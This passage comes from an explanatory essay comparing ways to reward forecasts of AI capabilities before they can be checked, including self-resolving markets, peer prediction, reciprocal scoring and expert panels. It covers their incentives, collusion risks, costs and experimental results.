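Here q is the participant's report and q₀ is the previous report. Suppose the organiser multiplies this payment by $100, and a participant moves the market from 10% to 20%. The participant earns about $13 if the market ends at 30% and loses about $8 if it ends at 5%.

To get an average of 50 scored participants with k = 10, the organiser sets α = 1 / (50 + 10), or about 1.7%. Because the end is random, everybody has about an 85% chance of being scored, whereas if the end were fixed, the last ten people would know that their reports couldn't affect their pay.

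The last participant can stand in for the truth because they know more than earlier participants. They see every previous report, which reveals the evidence behind it if everyone has been honest, and they add evidence of their own. Suppose an earlier participant thinks a capable system is 20% likely. They may expect later evidence to move the market to 50% with probability one in four and to 10% with probability three in four, which still averages 20%. If they expected a higher average, they should already have raised their own credence. Their best report is the average value they expect for the last report, r, so they should report 20%.

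There must be a gap between a participant and the reference because people could otherwise profit by misleading whoever comes next. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the market starts at 50%, and a participant's evidence can move their credence to either 49% or 99%. The next and last person has almost no evidence of their own. If the participant's credence is 49%, they earn almost nothing by reporting it. If they report 99% instead, the last person believes them and also reports about 99%, so the participant earns about 0.64 before the organiser converts it to dollars.

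A false report matters less as later participants add independent evidence. The designers show that the difference between a participant's credence and the value they expect r to have is at most:

¼ × ((1 − η) / η − η / (1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence can have under either answer, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence looks under the two answers, with 1 meaning identical. If each person's evidence points the right way 80% of the time, 21 later reports are enough to keep this difference below one percentage point. At 60%, the formula requires 149.

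The proof also assumes that participants are perfectly rational, are indifferent to risk, start from the same credence, and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Each piece of evidence must lead to a different credence, so that later participants can work out what earlier ones knew. These assumptions would be hard to meet on the power-cut question. The 149 experts would mostly have read the same few AISI reports, and experts who start from different credences may infer different evidence from the same reported credence.

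### When everyone agrees on an empty answer

All these methods have uninformative equilibria, stable outcomes in which everyone gives an answer that doesn't depend on what they know. One remedy is to ask many similar questions. In 2019, Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck described a family of methods under which people who agree on everything earn nothing and honesty is the most profitable shared strategy. But participants would need to answer about 20 questions if each had ten possible answers, and there may not be that many similar enough to the power-cut question.

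A self-resolving market addresses this by paying only for improvement, so nobody earns anything from the formula if everyone repeats the opening number. However, even an honest participant may prefer to repeat it and earn nothing rather than spend a week on research for a small expected profit.

Participants could also agree to report a number far from the opening one. Suppose the market opens at 10% and everyone agrees to report 99%. The first participant earns 2.22 for the move and the rest earn nothing, but the group can share the money. If 10% was a fair starting credence, honest participants can expect to earn at most 0.33 in total. The formula therefore makes such an agreement very profitable, though keeping participants anonymous and choosing them at random would make it harder to arrange.

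If the organiser scores each report against the report that comes a fixed, even number of places later, participants can alternate between 0% and 100% and earn unlimited amounts. The designers therefore prefer to score everyone against the same final report, which caps the organiser's losses.

Lehmann objects more generally that markets that pay out their own closing price resemble financial bubbles. Traders buy because they expect others to pay more, and no outside value pulls the price back. Srinivasan and colleagues can reply that honest reporting is stable in their market, but the agreement on 99% is also stable, and traders have to guess which of the two they are in.

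Experiments on simpler markets of this kind have given mixed results. In 2020, Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij asked online participants to estimate the share of black balls in an urn after seeing private draws. A market that ended at random and paid its closing price was as accurate as one that paid according to the true share. But many participants failed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed how the two markets differed. An earlier experiment by Christian Slamka and colleagues, with 78 participants, found that three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market and that none of them beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

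The organisers of a market on whether psychology findings would replicate paid out at the final prices when the replications took too long. None of the participating psychologists objected, and the prices later proved right about 75% of the replications. But everyone had traded believing that the replication results would settle the market.

### Shared mistakes and lone experts

Even if nobody colludes, people who make the same mistake can all earn good scores. For example, a whole group might have concluded from Mythos Preview's early failure in the "Cooling Tower" simulation that such attacks were beyond the model. The forecasters would have agreed and won prizes, even though a newer checkpoint soon succeeded. Srinivasan and colleagues exclude this problem by assuming that forecasters have independent evidence. Karger and colleagues rely on their forecasters' strong records, which offer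 less protection on a subject where skilled forecasters have underestimated AI, as the earlier sections showed.

An expert who is right when everyone else is wrong can lose money. Suppose a grid engineer knows of an undocumented way to restore power and puts the probability on the power-cut question at 2%, while everyone else puts it at 40%. Under reciprocal scoring, she gets an error of 0.144 if she reports her own estimate and zero if she copies the others. In a self-resolving market, she loses 0.90 if she moves the price from 40% to 2% and later participants move it back. UMA's penalty for minority voters also gives experts a reason to go along with the majority.

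The truth serum scores minority answers better, but only if they turn out to be more common than people predicted, so a single dissenter may still do badly. Letting participants publish their reasons would help under any of these methods. The engineer could explain how the repair works, and if the others believed her, she would no longer score badly for forecasting honestly.

### Is it better than just asking?

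When nobody can check an answer, researchers usually just ask people for their opinion and pay them a flat fee or nothing. Lehmann argues that more complicated rewards should be compared with this approach, and that people asked this way are mostly honest. A complicated reward has to improve on that, and it could do harm by confusing people or weakening their own motivation to be accurate.

Experiments by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in 2025 suggest that rewards can improve forecasts of unlikely events. They tested proxy scoring, which compares each person's report with a combination of everyone's reports. It improved accuracy over just asking, and did about as well as scoring people on real outcomes with the Brier score.

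Aurélien Baillon, Cem Peker and Sophie van der Zee tested peer betting, in which people bet on other people's answers. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one, and could do extra tasks to draw marbles from it. The researchers fully explained the payments. Those who bet on the true answer did the most extra work, followed by those who bet on their peers' answers and then those on a flat fee. People who did more work also made better predictions. This is good evidence that such rewards can encourage effort. But a 2025 study of a Bayesian market, which works in much the same way, found no improvement in honesty over just asking people.

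None of these experiments closely resembles asking experts about an unused AI capability. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes using peer prediction to periodically score forecasts that run to 2050, but doesn't test the idea.

### Compared with a panel

| Method | Speed | Main way to manipulate it | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | September 2029 for the power-cut question | Influence or deceive the judges | What nine people believe after studying the same file |
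| Peer prediction or truth serum | As soon as everyone has answered | Agree on an answer | How common each answer is |
| Reciprocal scoring | As soon as both teams have answered | Agree on an answer across the two teams | What each team thinks the other will say |
| Self-resolving market | When the computer ends it | Agree on a closing number | The last participant's credence, if people reported honestly |

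The panel is the slowest option, but not necessarily the most expensive. Nine judges paid $1,000 a day for five days would cost $45,000. Suppose a self-resolving market opens at 10% and the organiser wants 50 scored participants to earn an average of $1,000 each for their research. Honest participants can expect a combined score of at most 0.33 points, so the organiser would have to pay about $154,000 per point. A group that agreed to report 99% could then take about $340,000. Smaller payments would reduce this risk but give participants less reason to do the research. Reciprocal scoring is easier to budget for, because the organiser can fix the total prize money in advance.

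A panel is also less prone to shared mistakes than reciprocal scoring, although it can still make them. Its judges can question the people who ran a test, they must publish their reasons, and their pay doesn't depend on agreeing with anyone. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who finds a flaw in the test has to consider whether the other team will notice it too.

The other methods also have the problem of interpretation that LEAP ran into with its wording error. A median of 12% from reciprocal scoring means forecasters expect the other team's median to be about 12%. That equals their own credence only if they expect the other team to interpret the evidence as they do.

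An organiser could combine the approaches by making the nine judges the last participants in a self-resolving market, since Srinivasan and colleagues allow trusted people to fill that role. But nine people who have read the same file don't provide the independent evidence that the proof requires. An organiser who has already paid for a panel might as well use its mean credence directly.

Reciprocal scoring seems more useful for the years before the panel meets. A platform could use it to give forecasters provisional scores on the power-cut question, then replace them once the judges report. Atanasov and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2023 on past forecasting tournaments, using real scores for resolved questions and proxy scores for open ones. The combined scores identified skilled forecasters better than past records alone, especially when few questions had resolved. On extinction, where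 no panel would know much more than the forecasters, forecasters will only ever get provisional scores. A platform could sensibly keep the prizes small and also pay a separate group a flat fee for their own credences, to see whether the scoring changes the answers.
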